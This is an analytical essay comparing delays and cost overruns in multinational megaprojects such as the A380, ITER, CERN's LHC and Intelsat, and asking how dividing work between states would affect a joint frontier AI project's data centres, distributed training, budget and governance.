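Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected the best-known data on them. His *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine out of ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, go over budget. He finds that overruns occur in public and private projects and in every country with data, and that the record has not improved in 70 years. His database later grew to more than 16,000 projects of many sizes. According to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023), only 8.5% of them met their initial estimates of both cost and time.

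If each project has a 91.5% chance of missing at least one target, the chance that four independent projects all do so is 0.915⁴, or about 70%. All four would therefore probably miss a target even without a work-share rule. To blame the rule, critics need to show that a delay was unusually large or trace its cause to the rule.

Even very large overruns are fairly common. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023), excerpted at length in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, gives an average cost overrun of 120% for nuclear power stations. More than half of the stations went over by at least 50%, and the average overrun in that group was 204%. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope took 19 years instead of 12. The book also finds a risk of extreme overruns in aerospace and defence, among other fields.

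These figures are only a rough guide. Flyvbjerg's database began with 258 transport projects, and *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that it included every project for which data were available, so it was not a random sample. He also measures overruns from the final decision to build and removes inflation. ITER's increase from €5 billion to more than €20 billion is measured from an early estimate of an unfinished design, so the overrun appears larger than it would by his method. Measured from the 2016 baseline, the latest increase of about €5 billion is 23–28%, but that baseline already included ten years of setbacks, so this percentage understates ITER's overrun.

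National projects are an imperfect comparison too, because governments often favour domestic firms even when they have no foreign partners to satisfy. Flyvbjerg and Gardner describe how California hired mostly inexperienced American contractors for its planned high-speed railway, a kind of project the United States had never really built. The French national railway had opened offices in the state in the hope of winning the work. A comparison between ITER and a national reactor therefore tests the effect of dividing work between states, not the effect of choosing suppliers purely on merit.

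### The A380 and the Boeing 787

Boeing's 787 is the closest comparison for the A380. Boeing had no partner governments to satisfy and could choose its own suppliers. When it launched the aircraft in April 2004, it decided to let other companies design and build most of the structure. Mitsubishi made the wings in Japan, while Alenia in Italy and Vought in South Carolina made sections of the fuselage. Boeing planned to join the finished sections near Seattle within a few days.

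Boeing also avoided Airbus's mistake with design software. Shelley's *What can go wrong when you give IT the large*, written soon after the A380's wiring trouble became public, describes teams at 135 sites in two dozen countries working on the 787 through one shared system.

The 787 was delayed longer than the A380. Boeing had planned the first delivery for May 2008 and made it in September 2011. Sections arrived without their wiring and other systems, so Boeing's workers had to finish them in the assembly hall, much as Airbus's workers had done in Toulouse. Fasteners were also in short supply, a strike stopped production for about two months, and engineers found that the joint between the wing and the fuselage needed strengthening. By 2016 Boeing's accounts showed more than $28 billion of 787 production costs that it still had to recover from later aircraft. Not all of this was overrun,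 since early aircraft cost more to build than later ones.

A company can evidently cause this kind of delay by its own choice. The comparison has limits, though, because the 787's mostly composite structure was new for a large airliner and would have been hard for any team. National interests also played a part in Boeing's choice of suppliers. Japanese firms built about 35% of the airframe with support from their government, and a Japanese airline was the first customer.

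Boeing had more freedom than Airbus to change how work was divided. In 2008 and 2009 it bought out its partners in South Carolina and took over their factories, a step no foreign government could veto. Airbus already owned the factories in Hamburg and Toulouse, but moving work between them would have upset the French or German government. Boeing still had the longer delay, despite its greater freedom.

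The KC-46, a tanker that Boeing developed from its existing 767 airliner, is a looser American counterpart to the A400M. Boeing signed a fixed-price contract with the US Air Force in 2011 that required it to deliver 18 tankers by August 2017. It delivered the first in January 2019 and has lost more than $7 billion on the programme. The KC-46 did not need a new engine or a division of work between governments, so a fixed price that is too low can cause heavy losses without either.

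### ITER and national reactors

Flamanville 3, a nuclear reactor in Normandy, was a national project with welding and regulatory problems similar to ITER's, although no national project is quite like ITER. The French utility EDF began construction in December 2007 and expected to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. The reactor first supplied electricity in December 2024, and EDF put its construction cost at €13.2 billion in 2015 prices. EDF had started building before the design was complete. It later had to repair defective welds in the steam pipes, and the steel in the reactor vessel's lid contained too much carbon.

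Flamanville is an extreme case, so it makes ITER look better than a typical reactor would. Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecasting* covers 202 nuclear construction projects. Pressurised-water reactors, Flamanville's general type, took on average 61% longer than planned and cost 95% more. The medians were lower, at 40% and 47%, because a few very large overruns raised the averages. The study has cost data for just seven first-of-a-kind reactors, too few to estimate reliably how much a new design adds to costs.

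The table compares how long some of these projects took. The starting point varies between the launch of the programme, the contract and the start of construction, so small differences in duration mean little.

| Project | Work divided between states? | Planned years | Actual years | Longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A380 | Yes | About 5 | About 7 | 40% |
| A400M | Yes | 6.4 | 10.3 | 60% |
| Ariane 6 | Yes | About 5.5 | 9.6 | 75% |
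| ITER, to first operation | Yes | About 10 | 28, if the current plan holds | 180% |
| Boeing 787 | No | 4.1 | 7.4 | 80% |
| James Webb telescope | A small part | 12 | 19 | 58% |
| Flamanville 3 | No | About 4.5 | 17 | 280% |

The delays and cost overruns of the A380, the A400M and Ariane 6 fall within the range for projects run by one country or company. ITER's are much worse than those of most such projects, which could be due to work-share or the difficulty of fusion.

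Wendelstein 7-X, a fusion experiment in north-eastern Germany, helps to separate the effects of work-share from those of technical difficulty. It is much smaller than ITER, and a single institute, the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, was in charge of buying the parts and building the machine. Germany paid for most of it, and the EU contributed about a fifth. The institute had hoped to start the machine in the mid-2000s, but the magnets that confine the plasma are twisted into complicated shapes and proved very difficult to manufacture. The machine produced its first plasma in December 2015, about ten years late.

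After reorganising the project, the institute adopted a new schedule in 2007 and completed the main assembly in 2014, close to plan. But ITER adopted new baselines in 2010 and 2016 and met neither. One small project is weak evidence, but it suggests that fusion technology can account for a long first delay, while divided authority makes it harder to write a realistic second plan.

New technology can also make single-country projects fail completely. Flyvbjerg and Gardner give the example of Monju, an experimental Japanese reactor meant to generate electricity and make nuclear fuel. Construction started in 1986, but an accident, safety violations and long shutdowns followed, and the government closed the reactor permanently in 2016. Flyvbjerg and Gardner expect its total cost to exceed $15 billion.

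All these projects built unusual machines, with little chance to practise. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compared 203 space missions and found that SpaceX, which repeats and gradually improves its designs, was ten times cheaper and twice as fast as NASA with its one-off projects. NASA's missions often had harder scientific aims, so the gap exaggerates the benefit of repetition. But NASA was slower and more expensive even though it answers to only one government, which suggests that building something only once is a large part of ITER's problem too.

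### CERN's cash budget

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a weaker work-share rule. Its member states contribute cash each year, based on national income. CERN uses this money to design and build its accelerators and places most of the contracts itself.

CERN tracks how much work each country gets, but it limits the help it gives to countries with too little. Suppose the lowest acceptable bid for a contract is 10 million Swiss francs, from a firm in a country that already has its share. A firm from a country short of work bids 11.5 million. Because this is within 20% of the lowest bid, CERN can offer the second firm the contract if it agrees to match the 10 million price. If it refuses, the lowest bidder wins. This gives countries short of work some help without CERN paying more, though efficient firms may bid less often if they know that a rival can match their price.

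CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), fires beams of particles at each other in a 27-kilometre ring. In 1996 CERN planned to start the LHC in 2005 and spend 2.6 billion francs on the accelerator, not counting staff. In 2001 CERN found it needed another 480 million francs, or 18%. The first beam circulated in September 2008, about three years late. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection caused an explosive release of helium that damaged more than 50 magnets, and repairs took until November 2009.

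That is a good record for such a novel machine, but the cash budget was not the only reason. CERN already had the tunnel from an earlier accelerator and a permanent staff who had built several others. Some parts of the LHC also came in kind from countries outside CERN. The American laboratory Fermilab supplied magnets whose supports broke in a pressure test in 2007, and engineers had to strengthen the supports in the tunnel. The more damaging fault, in 2008, was in work that CERN itself was responsible for.

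The LHC's experiments rely much more on contributions in kind. The two largest, ATLAS and CMS, are detectors that record the collisions. Universities and laboratories in dozens of countries built the parts with money from their own governments, and paid cash into a common fund for shared items. CERN paid only a small share of each detector's cost. Both detectors were largely ready when the first beam arrived, although the accelerator's delay had given them extra time. ITER's method of supply can therefore work on a complicated machine. However, the physicists who built the detectors had a strong reason to make their parts fit together because they wanted to use them, whereas an industrial supplier to ITER earns its money from the component.

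A national project might not have survived long enough to compete. The United States began building the Superconducting Super Collider, which was larger than CERN's LHC, in Texas. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion, hoped-for foreign money did not arrive, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. CERN's members have a long-standing treaty and shared budget, which made it harder for any one parliament to stop the LHC. CERN had this political protection even though it gives its members much less control over contracts than ESA or ITER does.

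### Intelsat and buying on merit

Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites, came closer to pure merit-based procurement. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created, managed the network and bought the equipment.

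Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says that members could expect contracts in proportion to their investment only if their firms were competitive on price and quality. This condition greatly favoured the Americans in the 1960s. Pelton (2025) names the American firms Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace among the manufacturers that sold satellites to Intelsat from the late 1960s to the 1980s.

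By 1972 the United States had provided 52% of Intelsat's capital and received 92% of its spending, according to a chapter in a NASA history of satellite communications (Butrica, ed., 1997). Under ESA's formula, without the weights for technological interest, the United States would have had a return coefficient of 0.92 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.8. The other members together would have had 0.08 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.17, which is below the 0.8 minimum that ESA guarantees each member.

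Intelsat delivered quickly, launching its first satellite in April 1965 and covering the populated continents by 1969, five years after its founding. Forethought takes this as proof that a multinational project can build a strategically important technology. Awarding contracts on merit probably helped, but COMSAT also had an easier task than ITER's managers. American companies and NASA had already tested communications satellites, COMSAT had ordered Intelsat's first before the members signed their agreement, and each new generation built on the last.

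Intelsat's members argued about procurement when they met in Washington in 1969 to negotiate a permanent agreement. By then Intelsat was encouraging American manufacturers to include foreign subcontractors. *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) includes a French estimate that spreading the work this way had raised the cost of the Intelsat IV satellites by about 5%. The French delegation attributed the increase to more expensive parts and the cost of coordinating an international team.

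This is a rare direct estimate of a work-share premium, but France acknowledged in its paper that the comparison may be artificial, because nobody knew what a single firm would have charged. France wanted to keep spreading the work, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure. Britain, which also wanted to spread the work, suspected that the cost information came from a biased source and expected new suppliers to save money in the long run. France pointed out that competition had made it possible to bargain hard with the winning consortium, which cut the price by $9 million.

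The French figure is far below the 41–96% that British officials expected joint development to add to the cost of weapons programmes. The difference is plausible because Intelsat gave one manufacturer responsibility for the whole satellite and spread only some of the subcontracts, whereas the Eurofighter countries divided the whole aircraft. The added cost seems to depend on what the partners divide, so a single percentage for work-share would be misleading.

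Some Intelsat members objected even to a 5% premium, because countries with no space industry would pay part of it and get none of the work. India proposed technical assistance as compensation, and Poland, which attended as an observer, suggested a levy on the firms that won contracts. France was willing to accept a levy of 2–3%, reasoning that the 5% premium applied only to satellites and that launches cost about as much, so the premium was about half as large as a share of the combined cost. Britain opposed compensation because less industrialised members already benefited from a cheaper network.

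Most members of the committee's working group wanted to award contracts purely on quality, price and delivery time, but there was strong support for keeping the existing promise to distribute work where possible. The Americans lost much of their control in the wider negotiations. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, COMSAT gave up management of the network after a transition, and no member could have more than 40% of the votes.

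European governments also paid for their own satellites. France and Germany launched Symphonie, an experimental communications satellite, in 1974. According to an ESA history, Europe had to catch up with American technology to find a place in the communications satellite market. The uneven division of Intelsat's contracts was only part of the reason for this spending, since the United States had also restricted help with foreign communications satellites and launchers. Intelsat's experience shows that members can accept a very uneven division of work if they need the service and have no alternative, but they had less reason to accept it once they could build their own satellites.

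### The A380, A400M, Ariane 6 and ITER compared

The next table sorts the evidence on the four late projects by the role the work-share rule played. The rule is a direct cause if it led to a delay or expense that a central buyer would have avoided. It is a contributing cause if it made another problem more likely or harder to fix. Its role is unproven if nobody has traced such a link, or if similar projects without the rule did just as badly.

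| Project | Effect on delay | Effect on cost | Main other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A380 | Contributing: national teams kept different tools and methods | Contributing, through the cost of the delay; the normal premium is unproven | An unfinished merger, late cabin changes, and production that started too early |
| A400M | Contributing: political pressure favoured an engine consortium with no leader | Contributing, through the engine | A fixed price, an unrealistic schedule, excess weight and difficult navigation systems |
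| Ariane 6 | Unproven: comparable rockets were about as late | Probably contributing, by an unknown amount | A single-use design and few launches |
| ITER | Direct for part of it: agencies and suppliers had to negotiate changes | Direct for part of it: members paid for duplicate production and qualification | New technology, manufacturing faults, poor early estimates and regulation |

ITER is the strongest case against work-share because Bernard Bigot, its former Director-General, traced specific costs to dividing up procurement. But those costs account for only a small part of the overrun, and the defects in the vessel and the cooling pipes could also have happened if a central buyer had handled procurement.

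The table does not show what percentage of the delay and cost is due to work-share. The closest estimate comes from the British survey of joint weapons programmes, whose managers blamed cooperation for about 40% of the average delay. That includes time spent waiting for partners' budgets, so the part due to dividing the work is probably smaller. The figure should not be applied to ITER or Airbus, but it fits the general finding that work-share added to delays that would have been substantial anyway.

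### When dividing the work does most harm

Work-share did the most damage when the design was still changing. If every supplier has a finished specification, several countries can make the same part without much discussion, as they did with ITER's superconducting strand. The A380's wiring design was still changing, and each late change could affect parts that a team in another country had already finished.

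How much delay and cost work-share adds also depends on how closely the parts depend on each other. Britain can build an Airbus wing fairly independently because the teams agree early on where it joins the fuselage. A cable that runs the length of the aircraft has no such simple boundary. The A400M's engine and its control software also depended closely on each other, as do the sectors of ITER's vessel.

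These difficulties are manageable if someone has the authority to decide what the suppliers must do. CERN bought the LHC's 1,232 main bending magnets from three manufacturers in France, Germany and Italy, which was at least as much duplication as in ITER's vessel. But CERN designed the magnets itself, bought the superconducting cable and other critical parts for all three firms, and tested each magnet before installing it.

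Boeing gave its suppliers too much independence on the 787, but it could correct this by buying their factories. Nobody had comparable authority over ITER's Domestic Agencies, the A400M's engine makers or, in practice, the A380's design teams. ITER, for example, cannot buy out a member's Domestic Agency. As a result, technical problems on these projects lasted longer while people settled who could decide.

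## What a multinational frontier AI project would have to divide

Whether work-share would slow a joint AI project depends on which parts of the work its members divide. The table lists the main parts and shows whether several countries could share each one without delaying the rest.

| Part of the project | Can several countries share it? |
|---|---|
| Data-centre sites | Yes, if there are only a few large ones with fast links |
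| Chips | Any member can house them, but the project would have to buy most of them from outside |
| Electricity | Yes, because each site needs its own supply |
| Research staff | Partly: outside teams can take separate projects, but the core team works best together |
| Training data | Yes for collecting and labelling, no for choosing the final mix |
| Training runs | Only with very fast links, or with newer methods that researchers have published for much smaller models |
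| Safety testing | Yes, if the testers get early access to the model |
| Running finished models | Yes, if every site is secure |

### Sites, chips and electricity

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, estimated in 2024 that a European project would cost €31.5 billion over three years (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, *CERN for AI*). Chips would take €13 billion, the equipment that connects them €5 billion, buildings and cooling €6.5 billion, staff €4.5 billion, energy €1.5 billion and other running costs €1 billion. The most advanced data centres have become more expensive since then, but the proportions are still a useful guide.

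In practice the chips would be American, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. If the connecting equipment also came from abroad, 57% of the budget would leave the consortium, and members would have €13.5 billion of work to share. On average, a state would get back 43 cents of each euro it contributed as work at home. This would make a promise of work less attractive than it is at ESA, where most of the money can go to members' own firms.

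Buildings are easier to share out, but only up to a point. Juijn and colleagues recommend one to five campuses. If there are five, each would have about 40,000 NVIDIA GB200 superchips. They expect governments to be tempted to put a smaller site in every participating country, and warn that this would make training too inefficient. The EU's AI Factories, a network of public supercomputing sites, illustrate this risk. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up report for CFG, gives the limit on computing investment per site as €400 million. That buys about 5,000 superchips, an eighth of the number at each campus in the five-campus plan.

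Electricity is a good reason to use more than one site. The CFG project would need about 470 megawatts for its computing equipment alone, and several smaller grid connections may be quicker to get than one large one. NVIDIA, which sells both the chips and software for linking data centres, says companies can overcome limits on power, cooling and space by training at several sites.

### Staff, data and safety testing

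Juijn and colleagues want the researchers in a single city because there are so few of them and they learn from each other. The data centres can be elsewhere, much as American companies employ researchers in California and run data centres in Arizona. As evidence for clustering, they cite San Francisco's 17% share of the world's venture capital for AI. This shows that investors favour one place, but it doesn't measure how much time a team loses by splitting up. Google DeepMind has large offices in both London and California, though these share an employer, whereas offices in a joint project might each answer to a different government.

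Members can collect data separately, and experts in any country can label it. Some data, such as medical records, may have to stay in the country that holds it. A project can still use this data through federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cites work on this by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol. However, one team has to choose the final mix, because changing it for one language or subject can affect the model's performance in others.

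Safety testing is easier to place in another country, and testers may be more independent if they do not work for the team that built the model. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest Britain and Canada as founding members partly because both already have well-resourced AI safety institutes. But testers who see only the finished model will find problems late, when fixing them takes longest. Testers therefore need access during development, which means trusting them with the project's most valuable secrets. Juijn and colleagues would put their proposed risk-assessment unit inside the project's high-security area.

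### Why a training run is tightly coupled

An AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of data, work out how to change the parameters, and update them. The next step starts from the updated model, so the chips cannot simply do all the steps separately and combine the results at the end.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many. These chips exchange results many times within a single training step, which requires extremely fast links. Engineers therefore usually keep each complete copy of the model at one site. To use more chips, they run several copies at once, a method called data parallelism. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that each copy trains on different data, then synchronises its parameters with the others. In the usual version, every copy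 waits for the slowest before starting the next step.

The amount of data is a problem even when the copies synchronise only once per step. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. Sending it once over a 5-gigabit-per-second link would take about 53 minutes, whereas a training step may take seconds. A project can solve this by building a much faster network or by synchronising less often.

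### Training across distant data centres

Google has already trained frontier models across more than one site. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* reports that Google trained Gemini on groups of 4,096 chips, with a complete copy of the model on each group, and synchronised the groups within and between data centres. According to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*, the models trained across sites included Gemini 1 Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models.

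Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a much larger network, with 23 sites and 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable between them, and concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run across it is technically feasible. AIgazine's *Decentralized AI Training* gives the network's capacity as about 6 petabits per second, more than a million times that of a 5-gigabit link, and its delay as about 220 milliseconds. If each training step took 10 seconds and the chips were idle during the delay, the run would take about 2% longer. But nobody has built this network, and a real one would also have faults and congestion.

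AIgazine also reports that NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that companies can split the training of a large model between data centres if the links connecting them are good enough.

DiLoCo is a training method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Synchronising every 24 steps instead of every step cuts the data they send by a factor of 24. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts it by another factor of four, to about 1% of the original. The copies may drift apart between updates, which would make the averaged model worse.

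So far, this seems manageable for small models. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that earlier work had used the method for models of up to 10 billion parameters, with as little as one five-hundredth of the usual communication. With up to eight copies training in parallel, the models predicted text as well as conventionally trained ones. But researchers had paid less attention to how the DiLoCo models performed after fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for users.

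*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the groups were in four American regions connected at 2–5 gigabits per second, and the model was as good as one trained in a single data centre. A failure at one site did not stop the others. The *Guide* says training was 20 times faster than with an alternative method, but the *Decoupled DiLoCo* paper calls its own comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for it.

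A 12-billion-parameter model is less than a twentieth the size of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training over the ordinary internet is still far behind the frontier. Figures for the efficiency lost to distance are scarce, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says there is a loss but that it is hard to say how large. A joint project should therefore plan for dedicated fibre between a few large sites and treat DiLoCo as a possible improvement.

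The difficulty in doing this across borders is getting several governments to install compatible equipment by the same date and let one team control it. Borders don't make it technically harder. The signal delay depends on distance, at about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km of fibre, and many European capitals are closer together than the American regions in these tests.

Some newer training may also be easier to spread across sites. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that progress now depends heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Distant sites could produce many of the attempts and send them to a central site, which would update the model and periodically send back a new copy.

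### Running finished models

Running a finished model (inference) is easy to divide among sites because users' requests do not depend on one another. A data centre in Spain can answer a question without waiting for one in Sweden. Each site needs its own copy of the model and enough chips for the people it serves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that the cost of inference rises with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training does not. A state could therefore pay for inference at home and directly benefit its own citizens.

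Security is the main limit on spreading the work across sites. Anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without paying to train it, and every extra site gives thieves another target. Juijn and colleagues want central control over where the project stores the parameters of its most sensitive models and who can access them. If a member country cannot meet that standard, its citizens could still use the model through a data centre elsewhere, but the country would lose the work of running a data centre itself.

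### What the four main proposals would divide

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a partnership of middle powers. Tan and colleagues want a public-private company that links existing national laboratories. CFG's researchers favour a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal body that can take money from governments and companies, and they keep the earlier estimate of €30–35 billion over three years. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the author describes as work in progress, proposes a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

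| Proposal | Data centres | Research | Rule for jobs or contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Pooled, with some large concentrations | A few core facilities, fewer than the number of members | None |
| Tan and colleagues | Shared for training, local for inference | A few national laboratories at first | No permanent national quotas |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | One to five sites | In-house teams and outside programmes | No nationality requirements in hiring |
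| Forethought | Half in the United States, half in other founding members | One or more companies under contract | None |

All four would concentrate the most tightly coupled work but leave much of the political bargaining for later. If there are fewer core facilities than members, some members will get none. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that states could contribute money, computing capacity, data or staff and receive proportionate rights to use the models. This offers something to a state without a facility, but the blueprint does not specify who would choose the sites. Japan gave up its claim to host ITER only in return for work and other promises, so members may ask for a similar deal.

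Tan and colleagues give every member a clearer role. They compare the national organisations to airlines, which buy Airbus aircraft and fly them under their own brands. Members would share pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Each national organisation would then adapt the model to its own language and culture and run it in local data centres. This is a kind of work-share, applied where dividing the work does the least harm. Tan and colleagues also hope to win over open-source developers, but do not commit the company to releasing its own models openly.

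CFG's plan also allows for work outside the main laboratory. Universities and companies could join research programmes while an in-house team worked on the most sensitive systems. Countries that host a data centre or the research hub could pay for their own infrastructure, which resembles a contribution in kind. The project would license models to trusted companies for inference instead of running them for customers itself. Petropoulos and colleagues also want products and revenue to be divided fairly among contributors, which could matter more to some governments than construction contracts.

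Petropoulos and colleagues warn against copying the hiring rules of EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's public supercomputers. EuroHPC adopted nationality requirements and had only 36 staff after a recruitment drive that hired 21 people and missed its target. However, EuroHPC attributed the shortfall to its small administrative team and a shortage of specialists, so its record is weak evidence against nationality rules. Petropoulos and colleagues argue more convincingly that a project competing for scarce researchers should not exclude any of them because of their nationality.

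Forethought's plan could produce the most uneven division of contracts. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the possible developers Forethought names, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are all American-owned. American firms could then dominate the contracts, as they did at Intelsat. But the United States could not choose the developer alone, because that decision would need two-thirds of the votes and support from two-thirds of the founding members.

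Forethought proposes giving the other members control instead of jobs. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's parameters and divide them among the founding members. Two-thirds of these members would have to agree before anyone could unlock the parameters. These measures would make it harder for the United States to take over the project, but they could also allow a political dispute to halt work.

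### Five states under geographic return

A hypothetical consortium of five states, A to E, illustrates how the historical rules would affect this work. The states pay €30 billion over three years, of which €17 billion goes to foreign chips and networking equipment, €4.5 billion to staff, and €8.5 billion to buildings, electricity and other running costs. Only the staff and running costs, €13 billion in total, are work for the members, roughly the same proportion as in CFG's budget.

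If the managers choose locations on merit, they put the whole laboratory in A, which has the most researchers, and a data centre in each of B and C, which have spare electricity. D and E get nothing. The table shows the resulting return coefficients, and what happens if the consortium guarantees each member a coefficient of at least 0.8, as ESA does.

| State | Payment (€bn) | Work on merit (€bn) | Coefficient on merit | Work with a 0.8 minimum (€bn) |
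|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 4.50 | 1.15 | 4.50 |
| B | 7.5 | 4.25 | 1.31 | 3.30 |
| C | 6.0 | 4.25 | 1.63 | 2.60 |
| D | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.56 |
| E | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |

D and E need €2.6 billion of work between them, and all of it can come from the data centres. The two would host about 31% of the project's building, power and operating work. If they use their sites for inference, training can stay in B and C, and the laboratory in A does not have to move. Geographic return would then make construction somewhat less efficient but need not slow research.

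This result changes if the consortium copies ESA's practice of giving more weight to technologically interesting work. Suppose laboratory work has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0.5. The weighted total is then €8.75 billion, with €4.5 billion from the laboratory and €4.25 billion from the rest. States B to E pay 70% of the budget, so together they need at least 0.8 × 0.7 × €8.75 billion = €4.9 billion of weighted work. Even if they get all the buildings and power, they are €0.65 billion short.

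The consortium would have to move that €0.65 billion, about 14% of the staff budget, out of A's laboratory. If the project employs 3,000 people, that is more than 400 of them. Some could work on separate research projects or safety testing, but a government might insist on a share of the core team. A consortium that wants to keep its laboratory together should therefore give all work the same weight, or leave research out of the calculation.

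Timing would also be a problem, because ESA formally reviews its coefficients every three years and this project's entire budget lasts only three. D and E would probably demand their contracts before the project started, so the managers would have to allocate everything when they knew least about what they needed.

### Five states under national packages

If the consortium copied the early Airbus instead, each state would take one function. State B might prepare the data, A pre-train the model, C fine-tune it, D test it and E run it for users. The project would then have to pass each model through five countries.

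Suppose each handover takes a week because the next team has to check the work and ask questions about it, whereas a single laboratory could do many of these checks in an afternoon. A new model then spends four weeks in handovers before it reaches users. If D finds a fault that C can fix, sending the model back and returning it for another test adds two weeks. If the fault is in B's data, the model has to go through pre-training and fine-tuning again, which adds another four weeks of handovers plus the time to redo the work.

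The importance of each function also changes. When reinforcement learning became more useful, more of the work moved from pre-training to the later stages. Under fixed packages, C's share would have grown at A's expense, and A might have resisted. Tan and colleagues avoid this by letting members' roles change as their abilities develop.

National packages are hard to limit to buildings and power, because the rule gives each state a stage of the work. Inference is the exception, because E could run the finished model without delaying the next one, as long as it reported faults quickly.

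### Five states under in-kind supply

Under ITER's method, each of five states would build its own data centre and receive a fixed credit for it. If each data centre has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five are ready is only 33%. But a late data centre would disrupt the project less than a late part of ITER's vessel, because the project could start without it. If the sites were of equal size, losing one would reduce computing capacity by 20% and make the same training run take 25% longer.

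Incompatible equipment could be worse than a late site. Suppose four data centres finish each training step in 10 seconds, but E bought older chips and needs 15. If every site waits for E, the whole run takes 50% longer. Engineers could give E less data to process, or use a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets sites work at different speeds. However, the public test of Decoupled DiLoCo used a much smaller model.

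A fixed credit would also fail to reward members for opening their buildings on time. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that AI chips last four years on average. If a member receives its chips on time but opens its building a year late, the chips sit idle for a quarter of their life, yet the member still gets full credit. The consortium could instead give credit for each hour that a working chip is available to the project.

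The project could also exclude chips from in-kind contributions. The central organisation would choose one design, order all the chips and decide where to install them, much as CERN bought the critical parts for its magnet manufacturers. Members would supply only buildings, electricity and local operating staff. The best-connected sites could then train new models, while sites that were late or too far away could run inference.

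## Whether such a project could keep pace with national efforts

Middle powers that build a frontier model together will compete mainly with American companies, which answer to one government and choose their own suppliers. To keep up, they need enough pooled money, access to chips, leading researchers, quick decisions, and members who stay until the project succeeds. These conditions could fail together, because the United States might respond to a serious rival by restricting chip sales and offering individual members a better deal if they leave.

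### Money

Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published his plan in June 2026. The US government had just ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its Fable 5 model. Brookings explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so the company suspended the model for everyone until the government lifted the order. Leicht argues that if such restrictions continue, America's allies can be sure of having frontier AI only if they build their own. He breaks down the cost of about $500 billion over four years as follows.

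| Item | Estimated cost ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep political support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Computing capacity to use until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

These items add up to $486–511 billion. Leicht warns that his figures for computing may be far off, though he thinks the order of magnitude is right. The $80 billion for political support, about 16% of the total, would pay for cheaper electricity, compensation for regions that host data centres, and help for people who lose out because of the project. Little of this money would guarantee work for members' firms, so a work-share rule could raise the cost further.

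The plan comes to $125 billion a year. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, an average of about $140 billion each, so the project would spend nearly as much as one of these companies. Leicht considers this comparison misleading because the companies also need computers to serve billions of customers. He starts instead from the computing capacity one leading American laboratory plans to add, which he puts at about 3 million of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips. He also sets aside $25 billion for temporary capacity, which would last 20 months at the $1.25 billion a month he says Anthropic pays to rent one cluster from its competitor xAI.

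Pooling money makes sense only if the members can do more together than one of them could do alone. Let *B* be the joint budget, *p* the work-share premium, and *b* the largest budget that any single member could raise. The joint project gets more work done if

*B*/(1 + *p*) > *b*.

If work-share rules raise costs by 20%, $500 billion buys work that would cost $417 billion if contracts were awarded on merit, and if they raise costs by 100%, it buys $250 billion worth.

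Leicht compares the project's cost to Germany's special debt packages, which give an idea of *b*. In 2025 Germany approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund to spend over 12 years. Spent evenly, that is about €167 billion ($190 billion) in four years. Even if Germany could raise another $190 billion for AI, a $500 billion joint project would do more unless the premium exceeded about 160%.

The premium would probably be far lower, because dividing the work between members does not change the price of chips they buy abroad. In the Centre for Future Generations' budget, members could share out 43% of the spending. If work-share made that part 50% more expensive, the whole project would cost just over 21% more.

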